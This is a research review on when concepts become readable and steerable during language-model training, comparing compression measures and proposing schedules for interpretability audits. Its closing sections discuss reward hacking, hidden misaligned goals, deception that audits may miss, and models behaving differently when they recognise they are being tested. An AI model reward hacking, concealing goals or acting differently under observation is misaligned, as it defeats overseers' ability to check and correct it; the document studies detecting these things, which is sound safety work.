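Alignment can also appear only in a network's later layers. When Gemma-2-2B continued sequences such as the days of the week, a small nonlinear probe recovered the next item more than 90% of the time at layer 5, but the logit lens recovered nothing until layer 18. Steering had no measurable effect at layer 13 and worked at layer 24. Billa attributes such gaps to nonlinear encoding, but the logit lens tests only one fixed set of directions, so a concept could still be linearly readable along others.

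Some kinds of steering work without output alignment, though. The experiments in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. In one Llama model, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it in only 5.6% of cases. This is probably because the vector specifies the task and later layers work out the answer. Billa's measure suits vectors that push towards a particular next token, but it may be of little use for concepts such as anger or sycophancy.

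In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied a concept that models represent but do not express well. They gave eight finished language models text descriptions of technical drawings and asked how two shapes were related, such as whether two lines were parallel. Linear probes had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) between 0.68 and 0.72, compared with 0.125 for chance. The models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences for particular answers narrowed the gap between the probes and the models' answers, but most of it remained.

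In three of the models, the researchers tried to change "no constraint" answers to "parallel" by adding the difference between the average representations. At the greatest strength, this succeeded in at most 7.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 8.2% for random directions. They tried only two such changes and did not scale the strength to activation length, so a different vector or greater strength might have worked.

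Fine-tuning the same three models on 400 examples raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. The fine-tuning may have connected existing information to the output, taught the models new features, or both. Such a large change in behaviour from so little fine-tuning is also a reason for caution about the fine-tuned CrystalCoder checkpoints.

A layer may also contain much information that hardly affects the next token. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, the researchers split activations into components and removed as many as they could while preserving the model's predictions. They kept a median of 6.6% of the components, compared with 73% when the aim was to reconstruct the activations. The exact shares depend on the penalty they chose for keeping components, but a probe can clearly use many directions that matter little to the prediction.

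In other cases, a direction is hard to steer because the model also uses it for other computation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines a signal that a probe can read to detect errors on medical questions. About 88% of this signal overlapped with computation that the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was almost zero (−0.002).

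### What finished models imply about order

These results make it plausible that many concepts become readable before they become steerable. In an extreme example, Liang and colleagues found that probes for the relation between two shapes already scored between 0.48 and 0.55 in networks with random weights. Some of the information a probe reads is therefore present before training, when the network has not yet learned to produce meaningful answers.

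The usual way of building a steering vector, by subtracting one average representation from another, also makes this order likely. The vector is useful only if the averages differ, and a clear difference usually makes the concept linearly readable too. Wang and colleagues found that some grammatical concepts were readable within the first 0.5% of Pythia's training, but they did not try to steer with them. The steering studies used other models and concepts, so the gap between 0.5% and 68% is not a measured delay between a concept becoming readable and becoming steerable.

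Studies of finished models cannot show whether a concept that fails to steer was ever steerable, or would become so with more training. Billa compared five sizes of Pythia and found that 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in the smallest model and 9 of 23 in the largest. Alignment predicted steering less well in the smallest model (a correlation of 0.42) than in the largest (0.86). If early checkpoints of a large model resemble small models in this respect, alignment may predict steering least well early in training. The late changes in output directions described above also suggest that alignment takes time to develop, but Billa did not measure it across checkpoints.

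A direct test would be to fit a new probe and a new steering vector for the same concept at every checkpoint, without fine-tuning, and try several steering strengths scaled to activation length. Subject–verb agreement would be a good first case because the probability of the correct verb measures success without a judge.

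## Whether compression predicts when concepts form

If compression determined when concepts form, researchers could use a single compression curve for the whole model to decide when to look for them. But the same evidence could also mean that each concept forms on its own schedule, or that compression is a side effect of how language models are trained.

### The competing explanations

Conklin and colleagues write that Ge and colleagues' crosscoder features appear at training steps that match the expansion and compression on the information plane. On this reading, one phase of the whole model governs concept formation. The best argument for it is that around step 1,000, most features began to form, their directions shifted sharply, and they began to spread over more dimensions. Thousands of unrelated features are unlikely to start forming at about the same step by chance.

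However, Conklin and colleagues' measurements are a problem for this view. They found that Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training, so the features Ge and colleagues studied in that model formed long before any compression that soft entropy could detect.

The case for separate schedules starts with differences in how features form within the same model. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on wider context arose late, as induction features did, and well after previous-token features. Ge and colleagues also found that some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

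Chance also affects the timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia runs with different random seeds at each model size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different points in training across runs, and in some small models it never did. A whole-model phase could explain this only if the phase also happened at a different time, or failed to occur, in the same runs.

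The third explanation treats compression as a by-product. In Li and colleagues' toy network, unequal token frequencies, too few dimensions and the cross-entropy loss were enough to produce compression, even though the network only had to tell a few tokens apart and had no grammar to learn. This is the best argument for the by-product view, because it shows that compression can be explained without concepts.

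Even if compression is a by-product, it could still be correlated with concept formation. Networks learn common tokens first, so concepts that depend on rare words might form late, during compression, without compression causing them. Compression and concept formation could also follow separate schedules, since the by-product view is only about what causes compression.

### One timeline for Pythia

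Pythia is the only model family with published dates for most of these events. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked effective rank during training in three Pythia models, using seven sets of prompts that covered skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. Effective rank fell by 50–90% from its starting value, reached its lowest point between steps 32 and 256, and then partly recovered. On a further set of logical deduction problems, it was lowest at step 32, recovered by step 1,000 and then declined gradually for the rest of training.

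The formation of induction heads and a change in massive activations help put these dates in context. Induction heads are parts of the attention mechanism that help a model continue a repeated sequence by making B more likely after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) puts their first appearance in Pythia at roughly step 400. Massive activations are a few values far larger than the rest. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that in early and late layers they grew for about 60,000 steps and then shrank.

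| Pythia step | Event | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32–256 | Effective rank at its lowest | 160M, 410M, 2.8B | Billa |
| 32–64 | Fastest gain in readability of unigram log-probability, in five layers | 1B | Wang and colleagues |
| 64–1,000 | Most Concept Energy peaks for classification concepts | 1B | Wang and colleagues |
| About 128 | Features from the untrained network weaken and recover | 160M, 6.9B | Ge and colleagues |
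| 256–512 | Deep-layer representations move into the region typical of trained models | 1.4B | Song and colleagues |
| 297 | Fastest gain in readability of subject–verb agreement | 410M | Wang and colleagues |
| About 380 | Fastest gain in readability of parts of speech | 410M | Wang and colleagues |
| About 400 | Induction heads begin to form | 70M–6.9B | Formula from Aoyama and colleagues |
| 512–1,000 | Fastest gain in readability of unigram log-probability, in eight other layers | 1B | Wang and colleagues |
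| About 1,000 | Effective rank has recovered and starts a long decline | 410M, 2.8B | Billa |
| About 1,000 | Most features begin to form | 160M, 6.9B | Ge and colleagues |
| 1,000–2,000 | Fastest gain in accuracy on subject–verb agreement | 410M | Wang and colleagues |
| 10,000–100,000 | Most induction features form | 6.9B | Ge and colleagues |
| About 60,000 | Massive activations peak in early and late layers | 14M–12B | *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* |

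Going by these dates, agreement and parts of speech became readable while effective rank was recovering, before the long compression began. Most features started to form near the turn from expansion to compression, and more complex ones formed during compression. But effective rank declines from about step 1,000 to step 143,000, which is more than 99% of training. Almost anything a model learns late will therefore fall within compression, so the overlap is weak evidence that compression and concept formation are linked.

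The rows also combine different models and measures. Readability dates come from the 410M and 1B models, while feature dates come from the 160M and 6.9B models. Billa calculates effective rank from singular values instead of variances, and uses specialised prompts where Li and colleagues use web text. Billa's seven prompt sets contain 16 to 200 prompts, and effective rank cannot exceed the number of prompts. On web text, expansion may end later than step 1,000. If so, agreement and parts of speech would still have become readable during expansion, but most features would no longer start to appear when compression starts.

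### Why matching dates are weak evidence

A single compression curve cannot give different formation times for different concepts. If compression starts at step 1,000, the simplest prediction is that every concept forms then. Giving each concept its own delay would fit any set of formation times, so the delays would have to be estimated in some models and tested in others where compression starts at a different time. The main Pythia models are poorly suited to this test because they share their data order and many training settings, so agreement between two sizes is not fully independent confirmation.

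Widely spaced checkpoints can also create an apparent order. Song and colleagues note that Pythia has checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Suppose one concept forms at step 500 and another at step 520. The midpoint method Wang and colleagues use would date the first to √(256 × 512) ≈ 362 and the second to √(512 × 1,000) ≈ 716. The second would seem to take twice as long, although only 20 steps separate them. Concepts that form at steps 260 and 500 would both be dated to step 362.

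The checkpoint files can also be wrong. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that the Pythia-2.8B files labelled as steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights, so any measurement would look constant across them. This fault may not affect Billa's results, which used versions of Pythia trained on data without duplicates and stored in separate files.

Events with no direct connection could also happen at about the same time because they share a cause. Li and colleagues point out that the early collapse happens during warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising. In the small models that Billa trained from scratch, the learning rate rose for the first 1,000 steps, and the collapse happened between steps 200 and 1,000. If the learning rate controls the pace of all early changes, the collapse, the recovery and the first features could occur close together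 for that reason. Training the same model with a longer warm-up would show which of these events shift together.

Researchers can also choose from many whole-model curves. Effective rank changes direction at about step 1,000 and massive activations at about step 60,000, so a researcher who looks for a match after seeing when the concepts formed is likely to find one. In a fair test, the researcher would choose the curve and the event on it in advance.

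### Effective rank for individual tasks

Measuring compression separately for each task is one way to avoid the single-curve problem. Billa did this in six small transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, trained on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Billa computed effective rank from 200 examples per task and counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or above for three checkpoints in a row.

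Billa reports that effective rank collapsed before learning for every hard task at every model size, and concludes that effective rank can signal that a capability is coming. But the collapse happened within the first 1,000 steps for all tasks, and Billa classified tasks as hard because they took thousands of steps to learn, so the collapse was bound to come first. Almost any other change in the first 1,000 steps would also have come before learning on the hard tasks.

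A better test is whether effective rank predicts which of two tasks the model will learn first. The lowest effective rank separated hard tasks from easy ones 93% of the time, but within each group it predicted the learning order no better than chance.

The signal also occurs when learning does not follow. On the logical deduction problems, effective rank followed almost the same course in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, but the larger model's accuracy rose from zero at step 10,000 to 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end, while the smaller model's peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Even in the larger model, the signal came about 49,000 steps early, which is too imprecise to identify which checkpoint to examine.

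Billa also trained linear probes to predict the correct output from the last layer. At the last checkpoint before each task was learned, the probes usually scored much higher than the model. Part of this gap arises because the probe is scored on each token, while the model must get the whole answer right. In the smallest model, the probe for adding two-digit numbers was right on 75% of tokens. If errors are independent, that gives a fully correct three-digit answer 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time, close to the model's 43%. For sorting five numbers, a token accuracy of 98% would give about 90% correct answers under the same assumption, but the model's accuracy was 34%. So there is good evidence for sorting, but not for addition, that the answer was readable from the last layer before the model learned the task.

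The collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output, and in the smallest model the probes for addition, multiplication and sorting also improved most in the later layer. Billa takes this as evidence that the collapse reflects learning about the task, but also suggests that layers near the output adapt first because they receive the strongest gradients. Strong gradients could produce both the collapse and the better probes.

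### Compression in grokking

In small networks that grok, compression and better generalisation happen together. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measured compression with the linear mapping number. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear function in each, and the linear mapping number is a generalised count of those regions. It fell before the networks generalised, and as it fell, it was linearly related to the test loss. The overall size of the weights had a more complicated relation to the test loss.

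*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), by DeMoss and colleagues, measures a network's complexity by estimating how short a description of it could be if small errors were allowed. In networks learning multiplication with remainders, complexity rose as they memorised the training examples and fell as they generalised. A network that has found the rule can be described more briefly than one that has memorised hundreds of answers.

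Sakamoto and Sato later offered one explanation for both grokking and the compression phase on the information plane. They proved that the spread of representations within each class, measured over all possible inputs, sets an upper bound on both generalisation error and excess information about the input, so both bounds fall as the spread shrinks.

Grokking is good evidence that some form of compression can accompany a change from memorising to generalising, but it is weaker evidence about when concepts form. The two complexity measures describe the network's function or weights, not how much its representations retain about the input or how many directions they use. Networks that grok also see a small set of examples many times, so they can memorise them all and later replace the memorised answers with a rule. A language model that sees most texts once has less opportunity to do this.

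The internal mechanism can also form before the network generalises. Billa cites work by Nanda and colleagues in which measures of the mechanism for modular arithmetic predicted grokking before test accuracy rose. An audit that started only after test accuracy rose would therefore miss the period when the mechanism was forming.

### Predicting particular mechanisms and concepts

A useful predictor should give different times for different concepts and should not predict concepts that never form. It should be recognisable before the concept forms and remain accurate when a change in training makes the concept form earlier or later.

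Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads comes closest to meeting the last two requirements. They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Pythia uses B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which gives roughly 400 steps. Doubling the batch size would bring induction heads forward by 23% in steps but delay them by 55% in tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference.

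Predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts are step counts multiplied by the same B and C. A fairer test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit, which gave an R² between 0.77 and 0.93. Six of the 35 models were from the Pythia family, so the date of step 400 partly reflects the data used to fit the formula.

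The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of positions repeated an earlier token, induction heads formed if the same next token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. A whole-model compression curve lacks this kind of information about the pattern that induction heads use.

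The formula may not apply to other tasks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay induction heads, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that longer contexts provide more repeated pairs to learn from but also make the relevant earlier token harder to find. The first effect seems to be stronger in ordinary text.

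Even for induction, the apparent timing depends on what researchers measure. Attention on random repeated tokens shows induction heads beginning to form near step 400. Most of Ge and colleagues' induction features, which are in a middle layer and meet a stricter definition, arise after step 10,000. A model may start attending to the right token long before a crosscoder finds a distinct feature for the pattern.

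The local learning coefficient, λ, measures the complexity of a solution from the shape of the loss around it. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a circle whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower coefficient means more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

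Billa estimated the coefficient only in the smallest model, where it peaked near step 400 and then declined, with no distinct change before the model learned the hard tasks. This is hard to reconcile with a figure caption in the same paper, which describes the coefficient as rising together with accuracy on modular arithmetic, a task the model learned thousands of steps after the peak. Billa also cites a study by Hoogland and colleagues in which changes in a small language model's coefficient coincided with changes in its behaviour. A measure that changes at the same time as behaviour can help identify stages of training, but it gives no advance warning of them.

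Like effective rank, the standard coefficient produces a single curve for the whole model, so it can't show when each mechanism forms. Wang and colleagues cite a refined version that researchers have used to track individual attention heads, which could date each mechanism separately.

Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy gives each concept its own curve, but a peak can only be recognised once the curve has started to fall. When each checkpoint is saved at twice the step of the previous one, a peak at step 256 can't be recognised until step 512. The peak is therefore recognised too late to predict the formation of any concept that becomes readable before twice the peak's step. In Pythia-410M, this was true of four of the 12 concepts: parts of speech, dependency relations, noun categories and named-entity types.

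### An experiment to separate compression from learning

None of the studies above measured compression, readability and steerability at the same checkpoints. Billa's comes closest, with effective rank, probes and task accuracy, but it does not include steering. The study of emotions in CrystalCoder by She and colleagues tracked steering alongside a concept's share of variance, which is a local measure of compression.

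Even a study with all three measurements would only show that the measured quantities change together. A stronger test, based on Li and colleagues' toy network, would be to train a language model without the conditions that cause compression and see whether concepts still form at the same point in training.

One way to prevent compression is to remove the shortage of dimensions that is supposed to cause it. This would be better than replacing the cross-entropy loss, because the toy network learned only the most common tokens without that loss. A model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and 1,024-dimensional representations has enough room to keep all the tokens apart. The comparison model could be identical except for a narrow layer of, say, 64 dimensions just before the output. Both would train on the same text and have nearly the same capacity in their earlier layers, but only the second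 would have too few dimensions to keep the tokens apart.

A second pair of models could test the role of token frequency. One would train normally, and the other would give rare tokens more weight in the loss, so that every token in the vocabulary had the same total influence. Reweighting leaves the text unchanged, but it could also change when the model learns concepts that depend on rare words. A third pair could test compression directly, using a penalty that stops effective rank from falling after its early recovery. If all three interventions had the same effect on when concepts form, their different side effects would be unlikely to explain it.

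Researchers would then fit new probes and steering vectors at every checkpoint, for subject–verb agreement and for some concepts that usually form later. If each checkpoint came 10% later than the last, about 50 checkpoints would cover steps 100 to 10,000, and later concepts would require more. Researchers would need to train with several random seeds because some abilities appear at very different times in different runs. They should also compare models at equal loss, since an intervention that slows all learning would delay every concept.

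If concepts formed at their usual times without compression, compression could not be what makes them form. If they all formed late by a similar amount, even when compared at equal loss, that would support the idea that a phase governs when they form. If only concepts that depend on rare words formed at different times, token frequency would be the likely cause. If effective rank still fell with neither a shortage of dimensions nor unequal token frequencies, Li and colleagues' explanation of compression would be incomplete.

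Billa's small transformers provide a partial test because their representations have more dimensions (128 to 1,024) than their vocabulary has tokens (41), so they have no shortage of dimensions in Li and colleagues' sense. They still learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size, and training on one of the two exceptions stopped early. Their effective rank also collapsed early, as it does in Pythia, so neither the early collapse nor learning these tasks requires a shortage of dimensions. No one has yet tested whether language models can learn concepts without the later, much longer compression.

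## When to run interpretability audits during training

No measure of compression predicts concept formation well enough to set an audit schedule by itself. Developers therefore need a schedule that does not depend on knowing when a concept will form. They could audit at even intervals, at doubling intervals, or in response to either a change in the geometry of the whole model or a signal from one concept.

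With the six probes per layer that Wang and colleagues used, auditing one concept at one checkpoint of the 16-layer Pythia-1B would take 96 probes. The method Stecher and colleagues used requires a new sparse autoencoder for each layer at each checkpoint. A full audit of 12 concepts, with autoencoders on four layers, would therefore take 1,152 probes and four new autoencoders. Ten such audits during Pythia's 143,000-step pretraining run would take 11,520 probes and 40 autoencoders, however the developer spaced them.

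### Even and doubling intervals

Ten evenly spaced audits of a 143,000-step Pythia run would fall every 14,300 steps. The first comes long after Pythia's grammatical concepts become readable (roughly steps 300 to 500) and after most crosscoder features begin to form (about step 1,000). It can show that these concepts exist, but not when or in what order they formed. The schedule works better late in training, because a new concept waits at most 14,300 steps, a tenth of the run, for the next audit.

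If ten audits are scheduled so that the step number doubles each time and the last falls at step 143,000, they take place at steps 279, 559, 1,117, 2,234, 4,469, 8,938, 17,875, 35,750, 71,500 and 143,000. This schedule tracks early changes closely but includes no audits in the second half of training until the end. In a study by She and colleagues, steering towards anger began to work about 68% of the way through pretraining, which would be about step 97,240 here. The doubling audits would not detect this change until the end, 45,760 steps later, while ten evenly spaced audits would detect it at step 100,100.

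That date comes from a different model, CrystalCoder, and from checkpoints fine-tuned before steering. Converting it to a Pythia step also assumes that the timing depends on the share of the run completed rather than on tokens seen or learning rate. By the same conversion, the earliest steerable character traits in OLMo-3, at 0.22% of pretraining, would fall at step 315. The two converted dates differ by a factor of about 300, so neither is a safe basis for choosing a single checkpoint.

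A developer that saves checkpoints more often than it audits them can later work out when a late change happened. Suppose an audit at step 143,000 finds a concept that was absent at step 71,500. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a binary search would locate the change in about seven further tests, provided that the concept stayed once it had formed. This requires little more than storage, but the result comes too late to pause the run or change the training data.

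### A trigger from whole-model geometry

Monitoring effective rank takes little compute. Li and colleagues needed at most 7.7 million tokens per checkpoint, fewer than Pythia processes in four training steps. The measurement needs no labels, probes or autoencoders, so a developer could repeat it at every saved checkpoint and run a full audit whenever effective rank changed direction.

A developer following this rule would audit Pythia after the early low point (between steps 32 and 256) and again after the turn near step 1,000. Both are useful times to look at grammar. But on Billa's logical deduction problems, effective rank then declined gradually for the rest of training, so the rule would trigger no audits in the remaining 142,000 steps. The developer would miss a concept that became steerable at step 97,240 unless they had also scheduled a final audit.

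The rule can also trigger audits that find nothing, because effective rank followed almost the same course in a model that learned logical deduction and in one that did not. Effective rank is therefore better used to add audits than to replace scheduled ones. For example, an extra audit would be a sensible precaution if effective rank began rising again late in pretraining, as it did in OLMo-2 7B.

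### A trigger from one concept

A concept-specific signal can be much more informative, but it takes more work. To track Concept Energy for 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, Wang and colleagues needed 21,888 probes, as well as gradients from 1,000 texts at each checkpoint. The sentences need to be labelled only once because the same set is used at every checkpoint.

Training probes on less data could reduce the resources that audits need. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on as little as 1/64 of the data, the peak in Concept Energy was 0.98 to 1.14 times its original height (the median of three layers in Pythia-410M). Subtracting the control probe seems to make this possible, because without it the peak was 1.7 to 3.1 times too high. They tested smaller training sets only on parts of speech, an easy concept with plenty of labels.

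A developer interested in steering could track the steering vector instead. In one study, researchers built these vectors from 256 pairs of short prompts, which is far less work than fitting thousands of probes. When they compared vectors from different checkpoints, cosine similarity dropped suddenly near the point where steering began to work. They also took the inner product of the vector with the representations of new prompts. For anger, these scores looked like noise before 48% of pretraining and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%.

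She and colleagues describe these measures as heuristic cues. A developer can use a signal that changes at the same time as steerability to decide when to run a steering test, but it gives little advance warning. The checkpoints were 15,000 steps apart, so they could not have shown a shorter lead or lag.

A more basic limitation of any concept-specific trigger is that someone has to name the concept first. A probe for sycophancy, for example, is not designed to detect an unexpected form of cheating. Sparse autoencoders don't require naming concepts in advance, but someone still has to interpret their features, and Stecher and colleagues' early predictor of which features will last is too imprecise to narrow the search much. A crosscoder that compares many checkpoints can only be used in retrospect, because it needs activations from all of them.

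| Schedule | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten even audits | Late changes, within 14,300 steps | Timing and order of everything before step 14,300 | 11,520 probes and 40 autoencoders |
| Ten doubling audits | Early changes, by about twice the step at which they occur | Changes in the second half, until the end | The same |
| Change in effective rank | Reorganisation of the whole model | Concepts that form during a long, steady phase | Up to 7.7 million tokens per checkpoint, plus any audits it triggers |
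| Concept-specific signal | Changes in the chosen concept | Concepts that nobody chose | For Concept Energy, 96 probes per concept and checkpoint, plus gradients; for a steering vector, 256 pairs of prompts |

### A mixed schedule

The best way to combine doubling and even intervals is to use doubling until step 14,300 and even spacing afterwards, because each has the shorter worst-case detection delay in that range. With ten even audits, a concept is detected at most 14,300 steps after it forms. With doubling audits, a concept that forms just after the audit at step s is not detected until step 2s, almost s steps later, so the delay can exceed 14,300 steps only once s does.

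A developer who can run 15 audits could keep all ten evenly spaced ones and add five at steps 447, 894, 1,788, 3,575 and 7,150. The next audit would then come at most 14,300 steps after any concept that forms from step 447 onwards, and much sooner after those that form early.

If only ten audits are possible, the simplest way to improve the doubling schedule is to move the audit at step 279 to step 107,250, halfway through the last gap. The audits then fall at steps 559, 1,117, 2,234, 4,469, 8,938, 17,875, 35,750, 71,500, 107,250 and 143,000, and the longest gap shrinks from 71,500 steps to 35,750.

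The table gives the first audit after each event.

| Event | Step | Ten even | Ten doubling | Ten mixed | Fifteen mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement becomes readable | 297 | 14,300 | 559 | 559 | 447 |
| Most features begin to form | About 1,000 | 14,300 | 1,117 | 1,117 | 1,788 |
| A hypothetical mid-training concept forms | 40,000 | 42,900 | 71,500 | 71,500 | 42,900 |
| A concept becomes steerable at 68% | 97,240 | 100,100 | 143,000 | 107,250 | 100,100 |

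The ten-audit version is still weak in the middle of training, as the third row shows. Adding an audit just after step 97,240 would improve the 68% case, but it would tailor the schedule to a single result from another model. In practice, each audit would use the nearest saved checkpoint, so the mixed schedule for Pythia becomes steps 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 9,000, 18,000, 36,000, 72,000, 107,000 and 143,000.

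Between full audits, a developer could compute effective rank at every saved checkpoint and fit probes for a few important concepts in one or two layers. Both measurements take little compute. An unexpected change in either would be a reason to run the next full audit early. The developer should still run every scheduled audit even if neither changes, because concepts can form without any visible change in effective rank, and the probes cover only the chosen concepts.

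### Why a negative result expires

If an audit finds no sign of a concept, that result applies only to the checkpoint audited. For example, a probe for subject–verb agreement fitted at step 64 of Pythia-410M might correctly detect very little, even though a new probe fitted at step 1,000 would succeed.

Audit results can go out of date even after the first 1% of training, when features change more slowly. Stecher and colleagues report that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps of Pythia than afterwards. But the rest of the run is 142 times as long, so it would contain about 3.5 times as many of these changes. Although some of the changes may be artefacts of training a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, a low rate of change is still not a reason to stop auditing.

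An early audit can also find features that later disappear. Of the features active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter that fired most broadly survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter that fired most narrowly. Even when an early audit finds a specific concept, it cannot replace a later audit, because the finished model may have no matching feature.

A negative result also depends on how many texts the auditors checked. If a feature is active in one text in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no example (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Finding none in 1,000 texts rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. A useful audit report would give the checkpoint, the concepts, the layers and the sample size. It would also list what would make the result out of date, such as reaching the next scheduled audit, a new data mixture,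 a new training objective or a sudden change in one of the measurements that take little compute.

### Refitting probes and steering vectors

Reusing an old probe at a later checkpoint takes little compute, but a low score may mean that the concept has moved to a different direction. Stecher and colleagues put directions from step 1,000 back into the finished Pythia models, testing both the encoder and decoder directions of the long-lasting features. A feature's encoder direction determines when the feature is active, much as a probe's direction does, and its decoder direction is what the feature adds to the representation, much like a steering vector.

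| Change to the long-lasting features | Increase in loss, Pythia-160M | Increase in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder directions | 0.58 nats | 0.44 nats |
| Old decoder directions | 0.96 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Features removed | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |

In both models, using the old decoder directions did about as much damage as removing the features. An auditor cannot rely on a direction from step 1,000 in the finished model, whether the whole coordinate system rotated or each feature moved separately.

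Steering vectors from early in training can still work later, as those from OLMo-3 did on the finished model. Testing an old vector gives good evidence that the concept is still steerable if the vector works, but only weak evidence against this if it fails.

Refitting the vectors matters most around the time a concept becomes steerable, because that is when She et al. saw their vectors change direction abruptly. A vector fitted at the previous audit could fail at the first checkpoint where a new one would succeed.

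The old probe is still worth running beside the new one. If the new probe succeeds and the old one fails, the model still represents the concept, but in a different direction. If both fail, the concept may be absent, or the model may represent it in a way that no linear probe can read.

### Audits after pretraining

Each stage of post-training changes the objective, the data or both, so results from the pretrained model may not carry over. Effective rank changed direction between stages in Tülu 3.1, and Liang and colleagues showed that a few hundred fine-tuning examples can change behaviour greatly.

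Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates features' decoder directions but preserves their function. If so, developers would need new steering vectors after each stage, but their descriptions of the features would remain valid. The study did not test this prediction, and fine-tuning could also create features that pretraining had not.

A sensible minimum is one audit at the end of pretraining and one after each later stage. Comparing the audits before and after a stage shows what changed during it. For long stages, the same mixed schedule could restart from the first step. A reinforcement learning stage of 2,400 steps might have audits at steps 75, 150, 300, 600, 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400. This treats the start of each stage as a likely time for rapid change, an assumption carried over from pretraining.

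Some concepts may matter only in a particular stage of training. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating instead of doing the task, is an obvious example for reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect the signal in real time. A developer could run such probes during training and do a full audit whenever they fire more often than before.

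### Deception and hidden goals

The evidence on timing behind these schedules mostly concerns grammar, word statistics and emotions in models that are small by current standards, and none of it covers deception or hidden goals. The closest cases are the "evil" and sycophancy vectors in OLMo-3, which measure whether a model can write in a certain character, not whether it has a goal of its own. A hidden goal might form during pretraining, appear only in reinforcement learning, or have no single direction that a probe could find.

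Models with known hidden goals could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The teams analysed training data, tested the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders. Researchers could save checkpoints while training such a model and find the earliest one at which each method detects the objective. However, a deliberately trained objective might develop differently from one that arises by accident.

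Even a well-timed audit that finds no deception would not be conclusive. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects the conclusion that interpretability is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. That conclusion rests on a common argument that a deceptive model can easily produce the right words, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. If a method can miss deception at every checkpoint, running it more often adds little protection. Spending part of the budget on a different method may be more useful than another audit with the same one.

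### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already separates light, frequent checks from full assessments. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code commit to running "lighter-touch model evaluations" at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access, among other things. Each company has to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework.

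Companies must carry out a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market. They don't need to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so they have to judge when results are out of date. Two other commitments bear on that judgment. Companies must leave a safety margin that allows for possible changes such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

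The code does not set a number of audits or require even or doubling intervals between them. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people, but not probes or other analysis of internal representations. These are only examples, so a company could include interpretability in its checks. A mixed schedule would fit the code's structure well, with effective rank and a few probes as additional lighter-touch checks.

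Following the code is voluntary, but the duties under the EU's AI Act are binding. The code's chairs say, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that the code is one way to comply with the Act and that they drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026.

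### What developers report

Anthropic has described several uses of interpretability in assessing its models. One is studying evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case study.

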